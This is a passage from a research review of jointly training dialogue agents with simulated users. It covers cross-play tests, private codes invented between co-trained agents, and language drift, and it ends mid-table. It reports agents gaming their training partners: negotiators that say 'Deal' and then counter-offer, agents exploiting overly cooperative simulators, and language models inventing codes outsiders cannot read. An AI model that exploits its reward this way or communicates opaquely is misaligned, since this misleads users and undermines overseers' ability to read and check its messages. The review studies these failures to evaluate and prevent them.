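SGA-JRUD, from *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture*, is the most informative case because its developers tested the agent with more than one simulator. The agent and the simulator were both small GPT-2 models, first trained on MultiWOZ conversations. The developers then froze the agent and trained the simulator for 100 cycles of 128 conversations each. They kept the version of the simulator with the best results, froze it, and trained the agent for another 100 cycles. In both stages, each turn earned a reward of 1 if the conversation succeeded and 0 if it failed.

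Because the agent did not change in the first stage, any rise in the score during that stage came from a change in the gaps. Such a rise may mean that the simulator improved. A small supervised simulator may fail to ask for the postcode, and an agent tested with it will then score lower than it would with people. Training that corrects such faults raises the score by shrinking a negative gap.

After training, the developers had agents and simulators talk to each other about 1,000 goals from the test set. These are the success rates:

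| Agent | With the supervised simulator | With the reinforced simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 83.0% | 86.9% |
| Reinforced with the supervised simulator | 86.5% | 90.1% |
| Reinforced with the reinforced simulator (SGA-JRUD) | 84.1% | 92.9% |

The original table labels the simulator used for the 86.9% result "SGA-DS-RL", which is the name of an agent. This is presumably an error for "SGA-US-RL", the simulator trained with reinforcement learning.

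The developers stress that the jointly trained pair's success rate is 9.9 points higher than the supervised pair's (92.9% against 83.0%). But when the agent was tested with the supervised simulator, joint training raised its success rate by only 1.1 points, from 83.0% to 84.1%. Its inform rate stayed at 87.0% in that test, although it reached 95.0% with the reinforced simulator.

The same table gives an estimate of how much of the gain is specific to the pair. The developers did not make this calculation, so what follows is a re-reading of their results. Switching to the reinforced simulator raised the supervised agent's success by 86.9 − 83.0 = 3.9 points. If the switch had done the same for the jointly trained agent, that agent would have gone from 84.1% to 88.0%. It actually reached 92.9%, so the pair-specific gain is

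92.9 − 84.1 − (86.9 − 83.0) = 4.9 points.

Of the 9.9 points, 1.1 come from changing the agent alone, 3.9 come from changing the simulator alone, and 4.9 appear only when the trained agent is paired with the trained simulator.

The agent in the middle row serves as a control because it also went through reinforcement learning but never trained with the reinforced simulator. The same calculation gives 90.1 − 86.5 − (86.9 − 83.0) = −0.3 points, which is practically zero. The extra benefit an agent gets from the reinforced simulator therefore seems to come from training with that simulator, not from reinforcement learning alone.

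Each success rate has a standard error of about 1 point. If the tests are independent, the standard error is about 1.4 points for the 9.9-point gain, 1.7 for the 1.1-point gain and 2.1 for the pair-specific gain. The 95% interval for the pair-specific gain is roughly 0.7 to 9.1 points, so the gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. These errors account only for the sampling of test conversations. Retraining everything from a different random start could change the figures further.

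Success rates near 100% don't add up neatly, but counting failures instead avoids most of this problem. The supervised pair failed in 17.0% of conversations. Changing only the simulator multiplied the failure rate by 0.77, and changing only the agent multiplied it by 0.94, so both changes together should have brought it down to about 12.3%. The trained pair failed in 7.1%. For the control agent, the same method predicts 10.4%, and the actual figure was 9.9%.

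A gain that appears only when the agent is tested with the simulator it was trained with doesn't prove that the two developed a private code. The agent may have learned something useful that only a competent user brings out, such as asking for a missing detail, a question the supervised simulator tends not to answer. In that case, the test with the supervised simulator underrates the agent. But the same gain would appear if the agent had adapted to habits that people don't share. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing which simulator is more like real users, and the table doesn't show that.

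### Did the agent improve?

The developers instead argue that the simulator improved and that the agent learned more as a result. As evidence, they point out that SGA-JRUD reached a higher success rate than the agent trained with the supervised simulator. But each agent did better than the other when the simulator it had trained with played the user. SGA-JRUD led by 2.8 points with the reinforced simulator (92.9% against 90.1%) and trailed by 2.4 with the supervised one (84.1% against 86.5%).

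They also cite the 90.1% itself, because that agent and the reinforced simulator had never trained together. This is good evidence against the simulator having learned to talk only to its partner. If it had used words in a way that only its partner understood, it should have confused the other agent, but that agent's success rose by 3.6 points. The result is weaker evidence that the simulator is realistic, because a simulator that volunteers more facts would help any agent.

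The best evidence for a real improvement comes from recorded conversations, where the success rate was 71.5% for the supervised agent, 70.7% for the agent trained with the supervised simulator, and 74.0% for SGA-JRUD. People wrote the user's side of these conversations, so the agent could gain nothing from the simulator's habits. The 2.5-point improvement over the supervised agent is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it is only a quarter of the gain measured when the jointly trained agent and simulator talked to each other. Tests on recorded conversations can also miss some kinds of harm, because the next user message arrives whether or not the agent asks for it, and an agent that has stopped asking may score nearly as well.

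At least one published example suggests that joint training need not teach an agent to stop asking for missing details. A recorded user wants to stay three nights from Tuesday. The supervised agent announces a successful booking without knowing how many guests there are, while the jointly trained agent, SGA-JRUD, asks. The developers chose this example to illustrate an improvement, so it doesn't show how often the agent asks.

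Kottur and colleagues showed in 2017 that two programs can succeed at a task by inventing a language nobody else understands. The developers' last piece of evidence is a check for this. They measured BLEU, the overlap between the agent's replies and those that people wrote at the same points in the recordings. It rose from 18.1 to 19.1, so the agent still produced normal replies when a person had written the preceding message. The check doesn't cover what the simulator wrote, or what the agent wrote in reply to it. It would also miss a pair that used ordinary English but relied on the simulator always volunteering its dates.

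In a sample conversation, the two trained programs use ordinary English. In the original recording, the user asks for entertainment attractions in the centre of town, learns that there are none, and then asks about museums. The simulator asks for a museum straight away and finishes sooner. One conversation can't show a trend, but in this one the agent never had to deal with a request it couldn't meet.

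### Precautions during training

The SGA-JRUD paper describes two precautions, one of which is to train the agent and the simulator in turns, as Liu and Lane did. When both learn at once, each has a partner that keeps changing, so a reply that worked earlier may stop working. Freezing one while the other trains makes learning more stable, but it doesn't change what either is rewarded for. The simulator can still raise its reward by becoming easier to serve while the agent is frozen, and the agent can then adapt to the changed simulator.

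The other safeguard is supervised mixing, in which the developers alternated reinforcement learning one to one with further supervised training on the human conversations, to keep the system close to natural language. If a rewarded habit makes the human replies less likely, the supervised updates push against it. This should work well against strange wording. It probably works less well when the simulator changes how often it does something that people also do, such as putting all of the user's requirements in one message, because such a message is still normal English. The human conversations also give little guidance about situations that only arise between the two programs.

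The paper's ablations (experiments that change one part of a method at a time) varied the reward and which parts of the agent were trained, but not the mixing ratio, so it is hard to tell how much the mixing helped. The 4.9-point pair-specific gain appeared despite both precautions.

### A higher score and worse English

Two more co-trained pairs for MultiWOZ appeared in the same year. *Offline-to-Online Co-Evolutional User Simulator and Dialogue System* (Chi, Zhuang and colleagues, 2022) reported state-of-the-art results both in simulated conversation and on recordings. The other pair comes from *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, which found that the same agent scored higher in live simulation than on fixed transcripts. In each round of training, its developers picked 200 goals, updated either the agent or the simulator for 200 conversations while keeping the other fixed, and then switched to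 updating the other. The reward was again 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The success rate rose from 91.0% for the supervised pair to an average of 97.1% over five training runs. The supervised agent was tested with the supervised simulator and the trained agent with the trained simulator, so the 6.1-point gain is a matched gain, like SGA-JRUD's 9.9 points. The paper reports no test of the trained agent with a different simulator, and there is no good way to estimate how much of the gain would remain in such a test.

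The language got worse after training. The agent's sentences were less predictable to a GPT-2 model (0.87 against 0.79, where lower is better), and consecutive messages scored lower on a coherence classifier (93.8 against 97.1). When the simulator asked for a restaurant's postcode and phone number, the trained agent gave the postcode as "Cote is cb21uf." The scoring script checks for the name and the postcode, so this answer scores as well as a full sentence. A person could probably work out what it meant, but might not trust a booking service that wrote that way.

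Human-written conversations from the test set got worse language scores than the trained agent, with 1.44 for fluency and 93.1 for coherence. The developers say this is because the scoring models give better scores to common phrasing, and people vary their wording more. The scores are therefore somewhat useful for comparing versions of the agent, but a better score doesn't mean that the agent's language is more human.

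The developers then tried adding each language score to the reward, and the results varied widely between runs. With the fluency score included, the five runs ended with success rates of 96.9%, 96.4%, 92.7%, 88.4% and 79.6%. Their average of 90.8% is no better than the supervised pair's. With the coherence score included, the average was 88.8%. Even with the original reward, the runs ranged from 95.7% to 98.5%, and this spread of nearly 3 points is another reason to doubt the exact size of SGA-JRUD's pair-specific gain.

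### Why researchers now change the simulator during training

Researchers now argue for changing the simulator because they fear that an agent will overfit to one that never changes. *LOGIGEN* compared an agent trained with a simulator set to a low temperature, which makes a language model's replies more repetitive, with an agent trained with the same simulator at a high temperature. The first agent earned more reward, and earned it sooner. The paper concludes that this agent was exploiting the simulator's predictable replies while getting worse at the tasks themselves.

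Cai and colleagues respond by revising the training set-up as the dialogue agent learns. In their system, EAU, a coding agent reads the training logs and may edit the simulated user, the rewards and other settings. They cite Yu and colleagues as training the simulated user alongside the agent for a similar reason, to avoid overfitting. Yu and colleagues train the simulators themselves, whereas EAU's coding agent edits rules and prompts and can undo a change if the conversations look wrong.

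Cai and colleagues tested their agents with GPT-4o-mini as a fixed user, not with the simulator used in training. In ColBench, the agent must write a Python function from an incomplete description, and hidden tests check the code. An agent built on a 4-billion-parameter model reached 60.0% success there, compared with 43.9% for the best earlier training method and 20.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning with an unchanging simulator. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the user can also take actions, the average rose from 18.5% to 21.5%. These are crossed scores, so a private code between the agent and its training simulator cannot explain the gains.

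It is unclear whether changing the simulated user caused the gains. In a separate comparison on ColBench, Cai and colleagues trained agents with a language model as the user, with a rule-based user, and with an even mix of the two. Success rates were 20.0%, 17.7% and 21.3% respectively, and these differences are small compared with the variation between repeated evaluations. The full system also changed rewards and fixed bugs. One bug, a counter that ignored some of the agent's questions, had left 41% of conversations deadlocked. Fixing such a bug could greatly improve an agent without making the simulated user any better.

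Their records also show how readily edits to the simulator can make the task too easy. When the coding agent raised the number of facts per reply from one to three, the simulated user began to reveal the reference solution, and the coding agent reversed the change. Another setting was meant to limit how many facts the user revealed, but repeated facts did not count towards the limit. A filter meant to hide part of the answer targeted the wrong type of fact. In a matched test, such leaks could have inflated the final score. Here they could only affect what the dialogue agent learned, because the test user was separate and the coding agent never saw the test results.

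Cai and colleagues did not test with people, and they warn against treating their results as evidence of reliable behaviour with real users. Yu and colleagues argue that a single language model tends to repeat a few typical responses, so an agent trained with it learns a narrow strategy that works on those responses and fails elsewhere. They call this simulator collapse, and their remedy is the changing population of simulators. On three benchmarks covering persuasion, customer service and cooperation, training with the population improved performance with held-out simulators by up to 14% compared with training on one simulator. They report a similar gain in a study with real users.

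Training with a population of simulators makes a private code harder to maintain, because a code that works with one partner will fail with the others unless they all adopt it. A population offers less protection against the simulators becoming easier users. If they share the agent's reward, each can independently learn to volunteer more information, since that helps with any partner. The agent might then do well with the whole population without having learned to ask for information. Tests with held-out simulators and with people would expose this, so they are better evidence about the method than the size of the population is.

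A more varied simulator that never adapts to the agent may provide much of the benefit expected from joint training. Yu and colleagues also tried leaving the simulator untrained and having it write out a range of possible replies, from which one was drawn. This alone improved success with held-out simulators by up to 9%. *MIMESIS* used a frozen simulator that had learned from human conversations and from 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulator did better with each of the nine test users than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user.

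## Invented codes between agents trained together

SGA-JRUD's pair-specific gain may have come from a private code or from something more useful, and the published success rates don't show which. Programs trained together in simpler games often succeed by using codes that nobody else understands. Private codes are easier to study in these games because researchers can work out what each symbol means to each partner.

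### A question-and-answer game

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) describes a game played by two small neural networks. The answerer sees an object, such as a green dotted square, and the questioner does not. Colour, shape and style each have four possible values, which makes 64 objects. The questioner has to find out two attributes in a given order, such as colour and then style. The networks take turns sending single symbols, which have no meaning when training starts. After each network has sent two symbols, the questioner guesses both values. Both networks receive 1 point if the guess is correct and lose 10 if it is wrong.

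Kottur and colleagues trained the networks on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. They repeated this with different numbers of symbols, and in one version they also erased the answerer's memory between rounds.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Success on training objects | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
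| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

Random guessing would get both values right 6.25% of the time. The test was small. The scores in the last column match 20, 30 and 58 correct guesses out of 78 (13 new objects with six tasks each).

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two messages to name the whole object. Symbol 14 followed by 31 meant a filled red triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. The pair had in effect memorised a codebook with no entries for new objects.

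The second version gave the questioner one symbol per attribute and the answerer one per value, which allowed a simple, human-like code, but the networks didn't learn it. The questioner encoded its whole task in its first message, and its second had no consistent meaning. The answerer then used combinations of two symbols to distinguish the 16 possible pairs of values. The meaning of a single symbol depended on the task and the round.

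Only the third version produced a regular code. Without memory, the answerer could not tell the first round from the second, so each symbol had to mean the same thing in both. The questioner used X to ask for colour, and the answerer always replied 1 for blue.

That code is still private, because another pair could just as well use 3 for blue. Testing a pair on new objects exposes a memorised codebook, but it can miss a private code that follows regular rules, because the original partner still understands it. Likewise, if a co-trained dialogue agent and simulator failed on new hotel goals, that would be a warning, but success would not show that anyone else can understand them.

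### Swapping the partners

Researchers test whether a code is private with cross-play, in which they train several pairs separately and then swap partners. In the table of scores, the diagonal shows matched pairs, who trained together, and the other cells show crossed pairs, who did not. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, measure reliance on private conventions by subtracting the average crossed score from the average matched score.

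Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain why this gap can be large. In their simplest example, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair trained together settles on one of the nine and scores 1 every time. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so another pair will probably settle on a different one. If the pairs swap partners, the expected score is 1/9, or about 0.11. An agent that expected to meet a similarly trained stranger would do better to pick the 0.9 lever, but joint training gives it no reason to.

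The argument applies to any game with interchangeable parts. Let φ be a relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as exchanging two of the equal levers. If the policies (π₁, π₂) get the best possible score, so do (φ(π₁), φ(π₂)), where both partners have switched to the new labels. The reward in joint training therefore doesn't favour either pair. However, the mixed pair (π₁, φ(π₂)), in which only one partner has switched, may fail completely.

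Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, trains agents for the mixed pairs. Ordinary joint training maximises the pair's expected score, J(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ. In practice, each agent sees the game with its own randomly shuffled labels, so a code that depends on particular labels stops working.

"'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and must exchange hints. The game's five colours are interchangeable. Agents from an existing training method averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners, but 2.52 with agents from separate training runs. In one mismatch, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second". Other-Play raised the average between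 separately trained agents to 15.32, and combining it with an extra prediction task raised it to 22.07. Testing agents only with their training partners would not have revealed these differences, since all the versions then scored between 23.9 and 24.1.

Crossed scores can also overestimate how well an agent will do with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an agent trained the ordinary way. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the ordinary one. The ordinary agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Some of that 12-point drop may be because the players were not experts, but the Other-Play agent did much better with the same people.

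Retraining with a new seed is still an easy way to obtain a different partner. Wolski and colleagues compared changing only the seed with also changing details of the training program, using 11 versions with eight seeds each. In the cooperative game Yokai, crossed scores averaged 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions. This suggests that a new seed may be enough, but all the agents used Other-Play, which already discourages arbitrary codes. Ordinary co-training might be more sensitive to changes in the program.

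Other-Play itself is harder to apply to dialogue. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) argues that people don't always settle on the choice that is unaffected by relabelling, and often follow conventions from their own context and past interactions. English is one such convention, so shuffling the meanings of "cheap" and "expensive" during training would prevent a private code but also stop the agent from relying on what the words mean to people.

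### From 98% to 14%

Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, report an especially large gap. In their simulated task, a drone sees which of four sectors contains a goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The drone can send one of four symbols at each step. Chauhan and Bera trained 25 pairs separately and then tested all 600 possible mixed pairings. Pairs trained together succeeded 98.0% of the time, and mixed pairs succeeded 14.4% of the time. The mixed pairs, whose codes didn't match, did worse than a vehicle scripted to pick a sector and drive there without any messages, which succeeded 24.2% of the time.

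Chauhan and Bera tried several ways of translating one pair's symbols into another's, and the best still left at least 77% of the gap. A translation table would have closed the gap if the pairs had only given the sectors different names, as in the example of four words for four price bands. The symbols instead combined the goal's sector with the direction to steer, which probably explains why no simple translation table worked.

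An agent may not understand the code it sends. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents to find and pick up items together on a small grid, where each agent knew something its partner didn't. The pairs succeeded more than 95% of the time, but an agent paired with a copy of itself failed because it had learned to send one code and read another. The proposed remedies are to train each agent with more partners or partly with copies of itself. Either can lead a group to a common code, but neither steers the group toward a code that outsiders know. Hu and colleagues also trained a population of agents in Hanabi, but this did not produce high crossed scores.

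### Starting from fluent English

All these agents began without a language. Language models start from English, but training can still move them away from it, which researchers call language drift.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained a neural network to negotiate how two parties would divide some books, hats and balls, with each party having its own private values for the items. The network first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against a copy of itself with its points as the reward. When the researchers updated both copies, the messages diverged from human language. They therefore froze one copy as an imitation of human negotiators, so the other could gain only from messages to which that imitation responded well. They also made one supervised update on the human conversations after every four reinforcement learning updates.

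Lewis and colleagues give no figures for the version in which both copies learned, so the size of the drift is unknown. Even with both precautions, the agent was slightly worse at predicting human messages after training, with its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rising from 5.47 to 5.86. They note that this may reflect different choices about what to say rather than worse English.

A theoretical result helps explain why rewarding a model for success may not keep its language close to human language. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied language models that write out their reasoning and earn a reward only for a correct final answer. They prove that such training can increase the reward while the wording moves arbitrarily far from human language. This can happen because the reward depends on the answer and does not constrain the text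 before it. Supervised training on a fixed set of texts limits how far the wording can move.

Their result concerns a model's written reasoning, but a co-trained pair with an outcome check is in a similar position, because the check inspects the database and only the two programs have to understand the messages that led to the booking. The proof shows what training can produce, which may be very different from what it usually produces. In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, drift arose on tasks that the original model could not do, and separate runs from the same model drifted in different ways. A current language model can probably book a hotel without further training, so there may be less drift in that task than in difficult mathematics.

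### When language models stop writing English

Language models can also invent a code without further training. In *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), two models treated an imaginary alien. One saw the symptoms and could act on them, and the other had the treatment instructions. Each run had 15 rounds, with a limit of either 150 or 2,000 characters per round. In half of the runs, the models could also discuss earlier rounds outside this limit. The models' parameters never changed, so they learned only from the conversation history.

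With the tight limit and the discussions, GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 developed codes that a newcomer would struggle to read. One pair wrote "@L12gA" for a gentle 12-second tone near all six of the alien's faces, starting from the left. Average perplexity under the older model GPT-2 was about 1,700 in these runs and 320 in runs with the loose limit and no discussions. The codes helped, though most runs under the tight limit still failed. The models stayed in English and usually succeeded with the loose limit. With the tight limit but no discussions, they generally failed and did not develop new codes.

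Two weaker open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, stayed close to English under all conditions. They never succeeded under the tight limit and succeeded in only 30.8% of rounds under the loose one, so the task may have been too hard for them. Stronger open-weight models might well behave like the proprietary ones.

Dialogue training usually penalises extra turns but not extra characters, so it is more likely to produce an easier simulated user than an opaque code. A developer who also penalised message length would come closer to the conditions in *GLOSSOGEN*. Co-trained programs have no separate channel for agreeing on a code. Repeated updates might still produce a code gradually, without any discussion for the developer to read, but Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

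To test newcomers, the researchers brought in a new model after 14 rounds to replace the one that treated the alien. On average, the new model did better the more of the earlier rounds it had seen. Even Llama learned parts of codes that it had not been able to invent. Newcomers also asked what particular symbols meant. A capable test partner could therefore learn a private code during the test, which would hide the problem. To detect such a code, a developer should withhold the original pair's transcripts from the new partner, since a real traveller wouldn't have read them.

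### Fluent messages with private effects

Agents trained together can write perfect English and still rely on habits that people don't share. The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) distinguishes structural drift (changes in the language's form) and semantic drift (changes in its meaning) from pragmatic drift, where partners that have adapted to each other interpret a message differently from people. Perplexity can detect structural drift but reveals little about how a partner interprets a fluent sentence, and SGA-JRUD's BLEU check has a similar limit.

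*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) shows how agents trained together can invent a code even when their language stays fluent. In its experiment, a speaker describes one of two pictures so that a listener can pick it out. In one version, the researchers froze a captioning model and trained the speaker only to choose among 20 of its captions, so training could not make the captions less fluent. But if the listener learned along with the speaker, the two could still treat the order in which a caption names two characters as a signal for the left or right picture. The researchers also tried a fixed listener trained on human captions, which they expected to cause less drift.

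Even when its partner is fixed, an agent can exploit the partner's weaknesses using ordinary English, as Lewis and colleagues' negotiators did. The scores below are out of 10, with 0 for no deal.

| Negotiator | Score with the frozen simulator | Score with people | Deals with the simulator | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 87.9% | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 89.9% | 67.3% |
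| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 94.4% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score with the simulator by 1.7 points and lowered it with people by 0.4. In the last row, the agent also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue. The trained agents got better terms when people agreed to a deal, but people agreed less often. The agents tended to keep rephrasing the same demand, which worked better on the simulator than on people, many of whom walked away without a deal. The agent that planned ahead also sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. A fluency score would not have detected either habit.

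Cross-play might not catch simulator weaknesses either. Separate pairs choose different codes because the choice is arbitrary, but any agent can exploit a simulator that gives in to repeated demands. If all the simulators do this, every score in the cross-play table will be high. The same is true if they all volunteer too much information.

### How common are private codes?

The experiments with invented symbols show that a pair can score nearly 100% together and fail with almost everyone else. They give little evidence of how often this happens in practical dialogue systems, because their agents started without a language and had no reason to be understood by anyone but their partners. Even under these conditions, agents do not always develop a useful code. When Chauhan and Bera gave two robot arms a bar to move, pairs that had to learn a code succeeded 56.2% of the time, not significantly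 better than the 49.4% for pairs without messages. Pairs given a hand-written code with the same number of symbols succeeded 93.6% of the time.

Among the dialogue systems, SGA-JRUD provides the most direct evidence, and its results suggest that the agents did not develop an opaque code, but this is only one system. To get a useful estimate of how common private codes are, researchers would need to co-train many pairs of current language models on ordinary tasks, swap their partners, and check whether the pairs with the largest gaps in score between original and new partners also do worst with people.

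## Tests with simulators the agent has not met

A developer can also test an agent with a simulator kept out of training, which doesn't require a second co-trained pair. This simulator won't have learned the private code that the agent shares with its training simulator, but it may be just as easy to satisfy. If it is, a hotel agent that never asks for the dates will still pass.

### Reading a cross-play table

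Suppose a hotel agent scores 90% with the simulator it trained with and 70% with a held-out one. The 20-point drop may come from overfitting, from the held-out simulator being harder to serve, or from both. The developer can check by testing the agent as it was before training. If that version scored 60% with the training simulator and 50% with the held-out one, then 10 points of the drop come from the held-out simulator being harder. The other 10 come from overfitting, because training added 30 points with the training simulator and only 20 with the held-out one.

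Written out, the lost gain is

[M(trained agent, training simulator) − M(starting agent, training simulator)] − [M(trained agent, held-out simulator) − M(starting agent, held-out simulator)].

The same calculation, with its terms in a different order, gave SGA-JRUD's pair-specific gain of 4.9 points. Each bracket compares two agents that face the same simulator, which is the safest way to use a cross-play table. If one agent scores 72% with one simulator and another agent scores 68% with a different simulator, we can't tell from those scores which agent is better.

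An agent's gain can also disappear because the held-out simulator is flawed. The simulator may ignore sensible questions or fail to act as the user, which leaves even a skilled agent little chance to do well.

### The first cross tests

Researchers have known since 2005 that an agent's score can fall sharply with a new simulator. That year, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues fitted three simulators to the same 697 telephone conversations that Schatzmann had used to measure realism (*Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*). The crudest, the bigram model, used only the system's last action. The Levin model added some conventional structure, such as the probability that a user answers the question asked and also volunteers something else. The Pietquin model also gave the simulated user a goal and a simple memory.

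They trained one agent with each simulator to collect and confirm a flight's origin, destination, date and time. In the tests, an agent earned 25 points for obtaining each of these four facts and another 25 for confirming it, and lost one point per action. A perfect conversation therefore scored slightly less than 200.

The agent trained with the bigram simulator scored 129.9 when tested with that same simulator. This made it appear better than the best of the four hand-written telephone systems, which had scored 108.2 with real callers. But the agent scored 62.9 when tested with the Pietquin simulator.

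The agent had learned to rely on implicit confirmation, mentioning a fact in passing ("flying to London") without asking whether it is right. Callers in the recordings had sometimes replied after such a mention, presumably because the system had also asked them something. The bigram model had learned only that a reply could follow, so its simulated user replied even when the agent had asked nothing. The Pietquin user usually stayed silent in that situation, so the agent wasted many turns.

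In the reverse test, agents trained with the two better simulators still did well with the bigram simulator, where all three agents scored about the same. A developer who had held out only the bigram simulator could not have told a good agent from a bad one.

Schatzmann and colleagues also found a fault in all three agents, which opened by asking for all four facts at once. On average the agents requested more than 90% of the facts they were still missing, while the hand-written systems requested between 24% and 43%. Real callers would probably have struggled with so many questions, and the speech recogniser with their answers, but none of the three simulators took this into account. The agents had learned to exploit an overly cooperative user, and no pairing in the table could reveal this because all three simulators were too cooperative in the same way.

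As a check that didn't depend on a simulator, they measured how closely the telephone system's actions in 643 of the recorded conversations matched what each trained agent would have done. Conversations with a closer match tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.28 for the Pietquin agent, 0.21 for the Levin agent and 0.16 for the bigram agent. This order agrees with the cross test, but the correlations are weak, and a conversation can go well for other reasons, such as a clear telephone line.

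Later researchers used this method under the name "cross-model evaluation". Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues used it in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) to compare an agenda-based simulator with a neural one trained on conversations about restaurants. They trained agents with each simulator and tested them with the other. Agents trained with the neural simulator performed better, both in this test and with real users.

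The trial with real users mattered because, when two agents are compared on their two training simulators, one agent always has the advantage of having trained with the simulator that plays the user. If the developer looks only at the two crossed scores, where each agent is tested with the other's simulator, the agents face different users, and one user may be easier. A third simulator that neither agent has trained with removes that advantage, though it may still resemble one of the first two. The following year, *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* presented six simulators, built with different methods, as a common set on which researchers could compare their systems.

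### An agent that kept its score with one user and lost it with another

*LOGIGEN* repeated this kind of test with large language models and based the reward on the outcome. Its agents handle customer-service tasks in a database, and the reward depends on how many rows differ between the agent's database and the correct one. If the correct outcome requires two new rows, such as a hotel booking and a parking reservation, adding the first earns about half the credit. Breaking a business rule incurs a penalty. The task counts as a success only if the two databases match at the end, apart from technical details such as timestamps.

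The experiment trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user. The user's temperature was 0.1 for one copy and 1.0 for the other. If a language model assigns one word twice the probability of another, it picks the first twice as often at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.1 the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so it picks the first about 1,000 times as often. The low-temperature user therefore said nearly the same thing each time in the same situation.

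Both agents then took the τ²-bench test, once with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user and once with GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. With DeepSeek, the agent trained at low temperature kept a high score throughout training. With GPT-4.1, its score rose and then dropped. On the retail tasks, it peaked at around 600 to 700 training steps and then declined sharply. The agent trained at high temperature earned less reward during training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's. A developer who chose between the two by training reward would have picked the one that did worse with the new simulator.

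The outcome check did not prevent this, because the agent's successes with DeepSeek were real. *LOGIGEN* suggests that the agent had learned to phrase its questions so that DeepSeek gave extra hints or favourable replies. This is plausible, but score curves alone can't confirm it.

The paper also concludes that the agent's true competence declined, but the results don't establish this. The agent's score with DeepSeek did not fall, so it could still use the database and follow the rules when the user wrote like DeepSeek. It may have lost only the ability to cope with users who wrote differently, though that would still be a serious problem for a company about to put the agent in front of customers.

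A developer who saw the GPT-4.1 curve would naturally stop training at about step 650. This is a sensible use of a held-out simulator, but it makes the simulator less independent as a test. Because the developer has picked the version that scores best with GPT-4.1, that score is likely to be a little too high, for the same reason that the best of 100 pairs tends to have an error that raises its score. The final test therefore needs another simulator.

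### What happens when rivals face different users

In *LOGIGEN*'s main results, differences between agents can easily be confused with differences between simulators. Its best agent scored 79.5% on τ²-bench with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, the same model that had played the user during reinforcement learning and in the example conversations used for supervised training. Many of the rival scores came from tests with other simulated users. MUA-RL, TOUCAN and AgentScaler in the table below are other methods of training such agents.

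| Agent | Simulated user in the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *LOGIGEN*, 32 billion parameters | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, its starting model | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | 80.0% |
| MUA-RL, 32 billion parameters | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% |
| TOUCAN, 32 billion parameters | GPT-4o | 31.6% |
| AgentScaler, 30 billion parameters | Not stated | 61.8% |

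The first two agents faced the same simulated user, so training clearly produced the 38.8-point improvement with DeepSeek. How much of that gain would remain with GPT-4.1 is unknown. The loss may be modest, because the main training run used the high temperature that held up better in the smaller experiment.

The 32.5-point lead over MUA-RL reflects differences in both the agents and the simulated users, and the table doesn't show which user is easier. The lead is probably too large to come from the simulator alone. When Naous and colleagues changed only the simulator, GPT-4o's score moved by 17 points, about half that lead. The half-point difference from GPT-5 is no evidence about which agent is better. Testing *LOGIGEN*'s agent with GPT-4.1 as the user would have made most of these comparisons fairer, and the researchers had already used GPT-4.1 that way in the smaller experiment.

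### Five simulators built on one model

Suh and colleagues provide the clearest modern cross-play table. They trained copies of one small Qwen model in the same way and changed only the simulator. Three of the simulators were role-players, which are language models instructed to act as a user. The first received only instructions and the user's intent. The second began each conversation with a message written by a real person. The third received a description of a personality, such as an impatient user who wants short answers.

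The other two simulators had learned from messages that people sent to chatbots. One was available for training the agent. The second learned from conversations in a different period with different chatbots, and the researchers used it only for testing. All five simulators had the same base model. The scores below are out of 100, and the columns show which simulator trained the agent.

| Test user | Before training | Role-player 1 | Role-player 2 | Role-player 3 | Fine-tuned 1 |
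|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player 1 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
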